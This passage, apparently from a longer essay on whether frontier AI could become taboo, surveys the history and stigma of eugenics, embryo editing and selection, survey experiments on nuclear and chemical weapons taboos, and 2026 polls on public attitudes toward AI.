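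Germany's program was by far the largest and fastest. Special courts of doctors and judges ordered the sterilizations, and in 1939 the government began murdering disabled patients, eventually killing more than 200,000. The sterilization law was public, and American eugenicists followed it with interest. In 1936 Heidelberg University gave an honorary degree to Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office.

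Of these four countries, only Germany stopped in 1945, and it did so because it lost the war. Sweden's annual number of sterilizations peaked in the late 1940s. North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people, most of them after 1945. Japan passed its main eugenics law in 1948, while American forces occupied the country. Most of the judges at Nuremberg were American, and lawyers defending Nazis there cited *Buck v. Bell*, which was still good law in the United States.

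### When the stigma formed

Paul notes that recent scholarship has found eugenic ideas and practices well after the Second World War. This undermines the timeline in most popular accounts, in which better genetics and the Depression weakened the eugenics movement before the horrors of Nazi Germany ended it. Nearly all historians believed something similar until at least the 1970s, according to Paul.

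Scientists began to attack eugenics long before the mass killings. Ramsden (2006) quotes several of them in *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection*. In 1927 the biologist Raymond Pearl called it "a mingled mess of ill-grounded and uncritical sociology, economics, anthropology, and politics." In 1931 Lancelot Hogben complained that people had come to associate the word with anti-Semitism, snobbery and racial prejudice, and in 1938 J. B. S. Haldane warned that applying scanty knowledge too early would discredit genetics. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilization in 1930, and Catholics helped to defeat a sterilization bill in Britain, which never passed such a law.

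Eugenics lost funding after scientific opinion turned against it. In 1935 a committee of visiting scientists told the Carnegie Institution that the Eugenics Record Office's files were useless for studying heredity, and the office closed at the end of 1939. *Race biology* (Saura, 2020) compares two papers in the genetics journal *Hereditas* and finds that the intellectual climate in Sweden had turned from positive in 1921 to negative by 1939. A 1951 defense of eugenics failed to revive it.

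The wider public was slower to turn against eugenics. History News Network dates the change to the 1950s and 1960s, when people came to associate the word with Nazi sterilization. Library catalogs changed at about the same time. According to a study Paul cites, the Dewey Decimal system classed eugenics as a biological science from 1911 until the 1950s, after which librarians shelved the few new books on it under history or social science.

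Eugenics lost its scientific standing first, then its good reputation, and finally its laws. Stigma that comes before a legal change can suggest that it helped cause the change, but the gap here is so long that it suggests a profession's contempt for an idea may hardly affect officials who are already acting on it.

### New names for old institutions

Many institutions dropped the word.

| Old name | New name | Year |
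|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Eugenics* | *Annals of Human Genetics* | 1954 |
| State Institute for Race Biology, Uppsala | Institute for Medical Genetics | 1958 |
| Galton Professor of Eugenics, London | Galton Professor of Human Genetics | 1963 |
| *Eugenics Quarterly* | *Social Biology* | 1969 |
| American Eugenics Society | Society for the Study of Social Biology | Early 1970s |

Lionel Penrose, the London professor, was responsible for two of these changes. He opposed eugenics and disliked having it in his title. Ramsden quotes his 1961 complaint that the "stigma of eugenics" handicapped research in human genetics. The American society had different motives. Frederick Osborn, who had led it for years, wrote in 1968 that people were most likely to achieve eugenic goals under another name. He still supported those goals, although his version of eugenics was voluntary and rejected claims of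 racial superiority.

The stigma discredited the word "eugenics" and some eugenic theories, but it ended surprisingly few careers. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a committed eugenicist, was knighted in 1952. Otmar von Verschuer, who had mentored Josef Mengele and received specimens from Auschwitz, became professor of human genetics at Münster in 1951. Miller expects talented people to leave a stigmatized field, but eugenicists could stay in nearly the same field by calling it genetics, statistics or demography.

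Scientists also used the stigma against each other. According to Ramsden, American demographers blamed biologists after the war for the excesses of eugenics and kept population studies for themselves. By 1965, people who wanted the two fields to cooperate were shocked by how little researchers in each field knew about the other. A "reform eugenics" movement helped reunite the fields in the 1960s, until the argument over nature and nurture divided them again.

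The stigma also affected some legitimate questions. The historian Mark Haller recalled that studying the heredity of intelligence and behavior had seemed taboo in 1963. According to Paul, that changed within a few years, when the physicist William Shockley and the psychologist Arthur Jensen claimed that genes explained racial differences in IQ. Their claims provoked protests on many campuses, but the subject was no longer taboo.

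### Other reasons the programs ended

The genetics behind sterilization was weak, and not only because doctors misdiagnosed people. Many inherited conditions are recessive, which means that a person needs two copies of a gene variant to have the condition. Carriers with one copy are healthy and can pass it on. If *q* is the share of all copies of the gene that are harmful, and nobody with the condition has children, then in the next generation the share falls to

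*q* / (1 + *q*)

If a recessive condition affects 1 person in 10,000 and people choose partners without regard to the gene, the gene's frequency, *q*, is 1%, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 1/10,000. Sterilizing every affected person would reduce the number of cases by only about 2% in the next generation, and halving *q* would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years.

Reginald Punnett, a British geneticist, published calculations of this kind in 1917. Most European sterilization laws came later, so the calculations did not prevent them. Some geneticists thought even a small reduction was worthwhile. Many officials also wanted to save money on institutions and welfare, or believed that their patients would make bad parents, and better genetics could not refute those reasons.

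The slowness of human breeding better explains why governments never tried much positive eugenics. A politician who paid gifted couples to have children would be out of office before anyone could tell whether it had worked. Private efforts also stayed small. In 1980 an American businessman opened a sperm bank with Nobel laureates as donors, including Shockley. The other laureates withdrew after newspapers reported it, and the bank produced only a little over 200 children, none of them a laureate's, before it closed in 1999. No law restricted the bank, so its small output is one of the clearer signs of stigma acting by itself, although the laureates' advanced age was also a disadvantage.

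Courts and patients' rights probably did the most to end compulsory sterilization. In 1942 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that sterilized some criminals but not others, but the Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilized two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the consent form with an X. The resulting lawsuit revealed that federal programs were paying for the sterilization of 100,000 to 150,000 poor people a year, some of whom had agreed only because officials threatened their welfare payments. A judge banned the use of federal money for involuntary sterilization in 1974, and strict rules on consent followed. California repealed its sterilization law in 1979.

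These changes belonged to a wider movement that also gave patients the right to refuse experiments and psychiatric confinement. Memories of Nazi Germany made the cause more persuasive, but the movement might well have ended the programs anyway. Sweden required consent for sterilization from 1976, but there was little public shame about its old program until 1997, when a newspaper series made it an international scandal. Stigma therefore can't have caused the repeal there.

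The taboo seems to have made such programs hard to revive openly. When China drafted a "eugenics" law in 1993, foreign criticism led it to change the title, but much of the content stayed. Coercion continued where officials gave other reasons for it. India sterilized more than six million people in 1976–77, many under heavy pressure, to slow population growth rather than to improve heredity.

### Choices by parents

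Prenatal screening reduces the number of children born with certain inherited or chromosomal conditions, an effect that early eugenicists would have welcomed. Tests can now reliably detect an extra chromosome 21, the cause of Down syndrome, as early as ten weeks into a pregnancy (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). In Denmark, where the health service offers screening to every pregnant woman, the great majority of those who receive this diagnosis choose an abortion.

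Defenders of screening answer that the parents decide, and that they are thinking of their own family and not the gene pool. Some disability advocates reply that thousands of private decisions can express the same judgment about whose life is worth living. Most governments and doctors do not treat screening as a violation of the taboo, which applies to state coercion and to the word "eugenics" but largely not to choices parents make for themselves.

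### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point so that the sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, and according to Michigan Public's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025), people reviled the work as reckless and unethical, partly because nobody knew the technology's full risks. A Chinese court found him guilty of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison.

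His case shows that a taboo among scientists can fail to stop one of them. He worked mostly in secret, but he planned to publish and had prepared videos for the announcement, so he apparently expected admiration. The reaction did seem to deter others for a while. Denis Rebrikov, a Moscow biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos too, and then held off while Russian officials called it premature. But fear of prison may have deterred people whether or not they felt any shame. Eugenics was also only part of the complaint, since much of the outrage concerned the risk to healthy girls, who could have been protected from their father's HIV by ordinary means.

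For a few years hardly anyone proposed repeating the experiment, but that changed in 2025. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American startups that aim to edit embryos: Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked in the field for six years, had seen no sign before 2025 that anyone wanted to bring embryo editing to patients.

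Two of the three, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have since shut down, citing money issues and internal conflict, according to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a cofounder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which aims to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to Stein (2026) in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase back Preventive, according to Sharma in *This startup wants to edit embryos*.

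Technical problems and low medical demand are enough to explain why these companies have produced no babies, without invoking disgust. CRISPR often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can safely test just a few of them, so errors may remain in the untested cells. In one 2020 study that Undark cites, nearly nine in ten cells showed unintended edits, though newer tools are more precise. Medical demand is low because most couples at risk can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders found that embryo editing might help with fewer than a dozen American births a year. Max Berry, a cofounder of the company Nucleostream, concluded from this that editing is only worth doing for enhancement, such as having a smarter baby.

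Another obstacle is a provision that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for about a decade, which stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Companies have discussed getting around it by working in Honduras or the United Arab Emirates. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the more precise editing tools, also forbids licensees to use them for changes that a child would inherit. This restriction is close to the chokepoint Miller describes, although nonprofits don't need a written license for internal research.

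### Companies that rank embryos

Selecting among embryos is legal in the United States, and companies already sell it. Polygenic screening estimates an embryo's chance of developing a common disease or trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here each *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and each *b* is the estimated effect of one copy. Parents compare the scores and choose which embryo to implant.

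Embryo selection yields small gains for traits like intelligence. Suppose a score explains 5% of the differences in IQ among the general population, and about half of the variation in scores occurs between siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the highest of five embryos' scores is typically 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing that embryo rather than one at random would gain about 1.16 × 15 × √(0.05 / 2), or 2.8 points on average. The real gain is probably smaller, because such scores predict less well within families.

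Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* describes the outcry when Nucleus Genomics began offering, for $5,999, to "optimize" embryos for intelligence, longevity and eye color as well as resistance to disease. Critics spoke of eugenics, and one venture capitalist felt "nauseous." But in December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported that Nucleus was screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and still predicting height and intelligence, promising that parents could "have your best baby."

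### Public opinion of embryo selection and editing

Most Americans do not object to selecting embryos to avoid disease. In a survey of about 1,400 people, *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* found that 81% approved of screening embryos for cancer risk and 77% for schizophrenia. In another American survey, summarized by Progress Educational Trust, 58% had no moral objection to polygenic screening and 41% had none to editing embryos. About a third said they would be likely to edit an embryo to improve a child's chances of university admission. Far fewer Americans find human cloning acceptable.

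People distinguish more sharply between diseases and traits when asked directly about eugenics. In *Eugenics and polygenic embryo screening*, Barlevy, Furrer and colleagues (2025) found that worry about eugenics was more closely associated with disapproval of screening for traits than with disapproval of screening for conditions. The eugenics label may cause the disapproval, or people may use it to condemn something they already dislike.

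This distinction weakens once people have the information. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* reports an August 2026 experiment in which 735 Americans decided whether to test embryos and another 732 chose between pairs of embryos with known risks. The last column shows how much less often people picked an embryo with a raised risk than one with an average risk.

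| Attribute | Willing to test | Fall in chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behavior | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were on average less willing to test for low IQ and antisocial behavior than for the two medical conditions, but when they knew the risks, they avoided those two traits far more than poor eyesight. A similar experiment with 623 adults in China had much the same result. The scenarios were hypothetical and made the predictions look better than they are. Still, asking for such predictions seems to be what makes people uneasy, and customers don't have to ask if a clinic includes them in its standard report.

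Public opinion on gene editing is less settled. A 2020 Pew survey found that majorities in all 20 countries surveyed favored editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth. Yet Undark points out that majorities in 16 of those countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. The treatment depends on the research, so at least some respondents were probably reacting to the questions' wording.

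### Whether the label still deters anyone

Critics still use the word "eugenics" as a condemnation. *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'* (Ball, 2026) applies it to a company that lets parents select embryos. But defenders of embryo selection have become bolder. *Against Designer-ish Babies* (Pelliccioni, 2026) responds to an article in *The Economist* that endorsed embryo screening on the grounds that parents want the best for their children.

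Stigma doesn't seem to deter most customers who want to avoid disease. The market is small because screening requires IVF, which accounted for only 2.6% of American births in 2023. Stigma deters investors less than it did. In 2018 Jeffrey Epstein was willing to fund a designer-baby company as long as nobody saw him leading it. In June 2025 Armstrong announced on social media that he wanted to invest in embryo editing. The two failed startups may have struggled to raise money because the idea repelled investors, but young companies often fail for lack of money.

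Scientists are more cautious. Porneso writes that they are divided, but that professional organizations have called embryo-selection companies' promises premature and reckless. In 2025 the leaders of three societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks of inherited edits. That June, about 100 people met near Berkeley, California, to discuss editing embryos and other ways of changing human heredity. The organizers told them not to reveal who else was there, and a photograph posted afterward had two people's faces blacked out. But George Church, a well-known Harvard geneticist, spoke by video, and the organizers later put recordings of some talks online. In *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another*, Cross (2026) still calls the field "biology's most taboo frontier."

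### Does a taboo need an atrocity first?

Some people who doubt that AI could become taboo argue that society gave up eugenics, a promising science at the time, only after the Holocaust, when a government murdered millions in its name. They conclude that a taboo on building AI would require a comparable disaster. The argument has some force, because without Nazi Germany "eugenics" might just sound dated today, like "phrenology", and embryo-selection companies would not try so hard to avoid the word. Most of the renaming within the field also came after 1945.

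But Pearl, Hogben, Haldane and the Pope had all spoken against eugenics before the killing of disabled patients began, and the Eugenics Record Office lost its funding the year the killing started. Eugenic programs also continued after the atrocity in America and Sweden, and Japan passed its eugenics law in 1948. The memory of the atrocity took time to have an effect. Paul notes that hardly anyone was interested in the history of eugenics just after the war. Interest revived in the 1960s, when people had new reasons to worry about genetic engineering and claims about race and IQ.

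Neither the taboo on human cloning nor the first ban on gas shells followed a catastrophe. Horror at eugenics may have contributed to the cloning taboo, since both practices involve deciding which genes a child should have. Some critics of cloning did make that connection, but many others spoke of damaged babies or the dignity of the individual.

A small scandal at home may matter more than a larger atrocity abroad. American officials could not dismiss the sterilization of the Relf sisters as unrelated to a clinic in Alabama, as they could with Nazi crimes. The victims were children, the harm was easy to understand, and the government had paid for it. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm to spread well under those conditions. But the norm that spread only required consent, so doctors remained free to develop any genetic test that patients would agree to.

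## Experiments on how strong weapon taboos are

Historians can't be sure why American forces never used gas against Japan, because they can't rerun the war with a president who didn't detest gas, or without the risk of German retaliation. Survey experiments come closer to such a test. Researchers write versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as a weapon's chance of success, and randomly assign each reader one version. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so if one approves of an attack much more than another, the changed detail is probably the reason.

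People who hold a taboo against a weapon aren't weighing its benefits, so making it more useful should hardly change their answers. People who judge weapons only by their results should support a weapon more as it becomes more useful, and should have no preference between weapons that produce the same results.

### Support for a nuclear strike

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans' views on nuclear weapons depend on how useful the weapons are. The political scientist Erik Voeten described an early version in Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011). In one scenario, al-Qaeda had a nuclear laboratory in Syria. In another, the United States was retaliating for an attack on a cruise ship that had killed many Americans. In both, an American strike would also kill Syrian civilians.

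Some participants read that nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to succeed, and relatively few of them preferred the nuclear strike. Others read that the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, for example 90% against 70%. Support for the nuclear strike rose as this advantage grew, until a small majority preferred it. Most of those who still chose conventional weapons said they were worried about setting a dangerous precedent, not that nuclear weapons were immoral. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons is weak and has little in common with a taboo.

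Fear of setting a precedent is a practical reason, but it partly depends on the norm. As with gas, a first strike would stand out only because people already treat the weapon as a separate category.

CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 experiment in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed Americans arguments for and against nuclear use together, as people would hear them in a real debate. Counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages, but the warning that other countries might later use nuclear weapons against America or its allies still reduced support for nuclear use. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects, though that doesn't necessarily mean people lack moral objections. Sagan and Valentino found that messages need to contain something people haven't already considered, and most people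 have heard that killing civilians is wrong.

In an earlier experiment, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a choice like President Truman's in 1945 (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). In the scenario, Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war (Stanford News, *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, 2017). The president could send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. Sixty percent of participants approved of killing two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

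According to Zhang's (2017) report on a lecture by Sagan, 60% also approved when the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians. Approval therefore stayed about the same whether the bomb killed five or a hundred Iranian civilians for each soldier it saved. People who held a taboo on nuclear weapons wouldn't respond this way, and neither would people who were carefully weighing lives. Many seem to have wanted revenge. A large majority of those who favored the bomb thought ordinary Iranians were partly responsible for the attack on the ship because they hadn't overthrown their government. The type of weapon made some difference, since more people approved of a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians.

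Americans' declining approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is weak evidence of what they would accept in a new war. In August 1945, 85% approved of the bombing, and by 2015 only 46% thought it had been right. That decline gave a more hopeful impression than the experiments did, but the polls didn't make people choose between enemy civilians and American soldiers.

### Comparing six weapons

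Most of this research compared nuclear weapons with a single conventional alternative. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) compared six kinds of weapon in a conjoint experiment, which varies several attributes at once and estimates the effect of each. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults about a hypothetical conflict in which China and Russia were fighting Japan over resources in the East China Sea. In the scenario, the United States was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for enemy warships.

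Each strike had four attributes, chosen at random. The factory was Chinese or Russian, the strike used one of six weapons, it had a 65% or 95% chance of success, and it would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. That makes 72 possible strikes. Each person saw ten pairs, rated every strike from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve) and picked one from each pair. Because the attributes varied independently, the nuclear strikes were on average described as no deadlier and no more effective than the others. A lower rating for them must therefore come from the weapon itself or from what people assume about it.

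The table shows how much each change moved the average rating. The starting point was 2.84, the rating for a conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success and "some" deaths.

| Change | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological weapons | −0.76 |
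| Nuclear weapons | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

On these estimates, a nuclear strike that kills "some" people and has a 95% chance of success scores 2.84 − 0.91 + 0.18 = 2.11. A conventional strike that kills "a massive amount" of people and has a 65% chance of success scores 2.84 − 0.57 = 2.27. People thus slightly preferred the conventional strike even though it would kill far more people and was more likely to fail, a choice that someone who cared only about results would never make.

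Cohen's *d* also measures such differences, by dividing the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mostly differed from the other kinds by more than 0.5. Nuclear weapons differed from chemical ones by only 0.14 and from biological ones by 0.12, so respondents saw these three as nearly equally bad.

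Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support. Respondents also ranked deaths above the type of weapon when asked afterward, with 71.4% saying the number of deaths had been very important to them and 57.6% saying this of the weapon. But in the table, switching from conventional to nuclear weapons lowers approval more than going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount". People may not know what influenced them, or may prefer to give the more respectable reason. The ranking also depends on the wording, since deaths might have mattered more if the survey had specified two million deaths.

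The vague wording also makes it harder to identify a taboo, because readers may reasonably doubt that a nuclear bomb would kill only "some" people. When both strikes killed "some" people, approval was 1.11 points lower for the nuclear strike than for the conventional one. When both killed "a massive amount", the gap was only 0.70. Part of the objection to nuclear weapons is therefore probably based on a guess about how many people they would kill, though the gap may also have shrunk because ratings near the bottom of the scale have less room to fall. Still, the remaining 0.70 points is about as much as approval of a conventional strike fell when its death toll went from "some" to "a massive amount".

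The chance of success also mattered less to people when they disliked the weapon. Raising it from 65% to 95% added 0.27 points for a conventional strike, 0.15 for a nuclear one and 0.09 for a biological one. If the taboo were perfect, the gain would have been zero.

Fear of retaliation, the main rival explanation in the history of gas, doesn't account for these preferences. The share of respondents who expected a significant counterattack from China was 87.1% after a conventional strike and 87.6% after a chemical one. Respondents thought cluster munitions were the most likely to provoke a counterattack, but objected to them much less than to gas. However, the survey didn't measure how severe a counterattack people expected, and they could reasonably expect a worse one after a nuclear strike.

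When choosing between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65% chance, respondents chose the non-nuclear one 76% of the time. This looks like the opposite of what Press and colleagues found. One reason may be that China and Russia have nuclear weapons, while al-Qaeda doesn't. Another is that respondents saw six kinds of weapon, so a nuclear strike was rarely the only way to get a good result. The stakes were also lower than in scenarios where terrorists are building a bomb or have just killed Americans. The evidence is consistent with an aversion to nuclear weapons that is strong when there are decent alternatives and weakens when people think their own side is in danger.

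### Whether gas is worse than the bomb

In *The lesser evil*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) asked 2,350 Americans and Britons about nuclear and chemical strikes. Participants judged nuclear weapons more destructive but were more opposed to using chemical ones. If this result is right, the strength of a taboo doesn't depend only on how much harm people expect.

A possible reason is that people associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states. Most governments with nuclear weapons are powerful and respected, whereas the best-known recent users of gas were Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad. This fits Richard Price's account of how gas became a mark of uncivilized countries. It also suggests that a technology's reputation depends partly on who uses it.

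Allison and colleagues found the reverse order, with nuclear weapons the least popular. They suggest this is because their survey gave people no reason to think of rogue states. The survey also began with a short description of each weapon, which may have reminded people what a nuclear bomb does. The gap they found between the two weapons is small enough that a modest change in the story might reverse it. Neither result is much evidence that one taboo is far stronger than the other.

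### People who hide their support

All these experiments assume that people answer honestly. Someone willing to use gas may tell an interviewer they oppose it for fear of what others would think, which is called preference falsification. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2022) distinguishes sincere norm-holders, who oppose using gas, from insincere ones, who only say they do. A direct question can't separate them, because both give the same answer.

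A list experiment can estimate how many people are hiding their views without exposing any of them. In an invented example, researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. The first group reads three policies, such as raising soldiers' pay, closing bases abroad and bringing back the draft. The second group reads the same three plus a fourth, using chemical weapons in war. Participants report only how many policies they support, so an answer of "two" from someone in the second group doesn't reveal whether that person supports using chemical weapons.

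Suppose the first group supports 1.60 policies on average and the second 1.85. The groups are otherwise alike, so the difference has to come from the fourth policy:

1.85 − 1.60 = 0.25

About 25% of people therefore support using chemical weapons. If only 10% of a similar group say so when asked directly, about 15% are hiding their support.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error on the 25% is about 8 percentage points either way. Careless answers can also distort the result. A person who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, so if 5% of people did this, they would add 2.5 points to the apparent support for gas. Researchers also have to avoid lists on which many people support everything, because an answer of "four" reveals that the person supports gas.

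In three list experiments, Blair, Chu and Schwartz found that between 10% and 17% of Americans hide their support for using chemical weapons when asked directly. In an article republished by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), they estimate that about 15% of the public secretly support their use and about 10% openly do, for a total of about a quarter.

Stigma can thus lead people who would accept using a weapon to hide that view. But most stated opposition is sincere. If 90% of people say they oppose using gas and 75% really do, five in six of those who say so mean it.

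Hidden supporters of using gas may matter out of proportion to their numbers, because they can vote in secret for a candidate who wants to use it, and a shock like the attacks of September 11, 2001 could lead them to speak up together. The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise people: when citizens pretend to support a regime, nobody knows how many would abandon it, perhaps not even the citizens themselves. A taboo that depends on pretense could also collapse suddenly once a few respected people break it.

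But insincere support for a norm is better than none. The three researchers take the need to hide such views as a sign that the norm is stronger than it was in the First World War. An official who privately wants to use gas but never dares to propose it has much the same effect on policy as one who finds it repulsive. The two behave differently when they can act in secret or when someone else proposes using gas first.

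### Soldiers who had felt tear gas

Most of these surveys questioned civilians in peacetime. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) uses a declassified survey of American enlisted soldiers in Hawaii in 1944. They were fighting a total war against Japan, which had used gas in China. Up to 91% supported using chemical weapons against Japan, but 67% supported it only in retaliation and just 24% wanted to use gas first.

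Disgust at gas can't have been very strong if nine in ten soldiers were willing to use it. Yet most of them opposed using it first, which was all the Geneva Protocol prohibited in practice, even though their own country hadn't joined the Protocol. The survey results fit either a belief that starting a gas war was wrong or a fear of retaliation.

The Army exposed some of these troops to tear gas in training, as it still does with recruits. The exposed soldiers were less likely to support using chemical weapons. Exposure may have made them sympathize with the victims or taught them how miserable it would be to fight in gas themselves. Experience doesn't always have this effect, since B. H. Liddell Hart later recommended gas even though the Germans had gassed him. Still, the result suggests that physical experience of a weapon can strengthen a taboo even in wartime, whereas legal and moral arguments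 did little in Sagan and Valentino's 2025 experiment.

### From questionnaires to decisions

Approving of a nuclear strike in a survey has no real consequences. Sagan and Valentino think this makes their result an underestimate of public support, because a story can't reproduce the urgency and emotion that many Americans felt in 1945. In *The Trump Taboo Test*, Gelpi and Assaf (2020) are more sceptical of such stories, describing them as fictitious and lacking real political stakes. They based their own experiment on Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. In a real crisis, people would also hear politicians, generals and allies arguing, and some of them would call using the bomb monstrous. Presenting a nuclear strike as one of two reasonable options in a questionnaire makes it more thinkable.

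The people who would give the order may also think differently from the public. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, found substantial gaps between the two groups. Public opinion can still influence decision-makers. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which information about public opinion changed politicians' views on foreign policy, and in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. But a president can hardly poll the public before deciding, and might misjudge what people would accept.

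People may also apply a taboo more strictly to others than to themselves. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) cites research by Joshua Schwartz, who co-authored the list experiments, that found Americans are much more likely to call a nuclear strike unacceptable when an adversary carries it out than when the United States does.

The experiments also don't measure opinions about building weapons, because in each story the weapon already exists and participants decide only whether to fire it. Opinions about possessing weapons can be quite different from opinions about using them. In a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, reported in the same article, many supported both nuclear disarmament and nuclear deterrence, which requires someone to keep the weapons. They may want all countries to disarm together but not want their own to disarm first. In an earlier survey, 65%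 of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through an international treaty, although a similar share approved of bombing Iran in Sagan and Valentino's story.

A taboo on building frontier AI would have to work before anyone had used the system to do harm. Researchers could test for a comparable taboo on building weapons by asking people whether they would shun a chemist who had developed a nerve agent that no army ever used, and randomly varying whether the chemist's country had enemies that were developing one too. Studies of moral conviction about AI come closer to testing for such a taboo, because they measure whether people would still object to the technology if it proved safe and useful.

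## Opinion polls on AI and on banning its most advanced forms

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to regulate it. In polls, the share who want to ban its most advanced forms ranges from about a fifth to about two-thirds, depending on the other options offered. If building such AI were taboo, those options should affect the results much less. Human cloning is a useful comparison for judging how widespread such opposition can become.

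### The pace of AI

In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% thought AI was moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic.

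In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and other researchers backed him. There is little sign that this changed public attitudes toward AI. The research center AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

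That is almost identical to Pew's 63%, but hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll was unsure. Among the people who gave Pew an opinion, 75% (63 out of 84) thought AI was advancing too quickly, so the two polls could just as easily suggest that worry had fallen. Comparing answers to a question that one pollster has repeated is safer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives at the end of September, little changed from March.

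Few of the people who think AI is moving too fast want it to stop for good. When Quinnipiac offered four views of what AI companies should do, 47% of people chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems only until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These preferences don't suggest a taboo, since people who consider an act forbidden don't usually ask for it to happen more slowly.

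### Favorability and trust

AI is unpopular. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 2026, and found that 26% viewed AI favorably and 46% negatively. Only Iran, at 8%, had a lower favorable rating in the survey, which also covered President Trump and the immigration agency ICE (Washington Times, 2026). Most voters (57%) thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite.

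This dislike is less stable than opposition to cloning. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but no higher than the 40% in 2023. The share who call human cloning wrong has stayed between 81% and 90% for 25 years. Gallup's 39% is well below Quinnipiac's 53%, partly because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal harm and good, which 52% did.

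Many people also distrust the companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Stigma could grow out of this distrust, but someone who distrusts OpenAI may be happy for a university or a government to build the same system.

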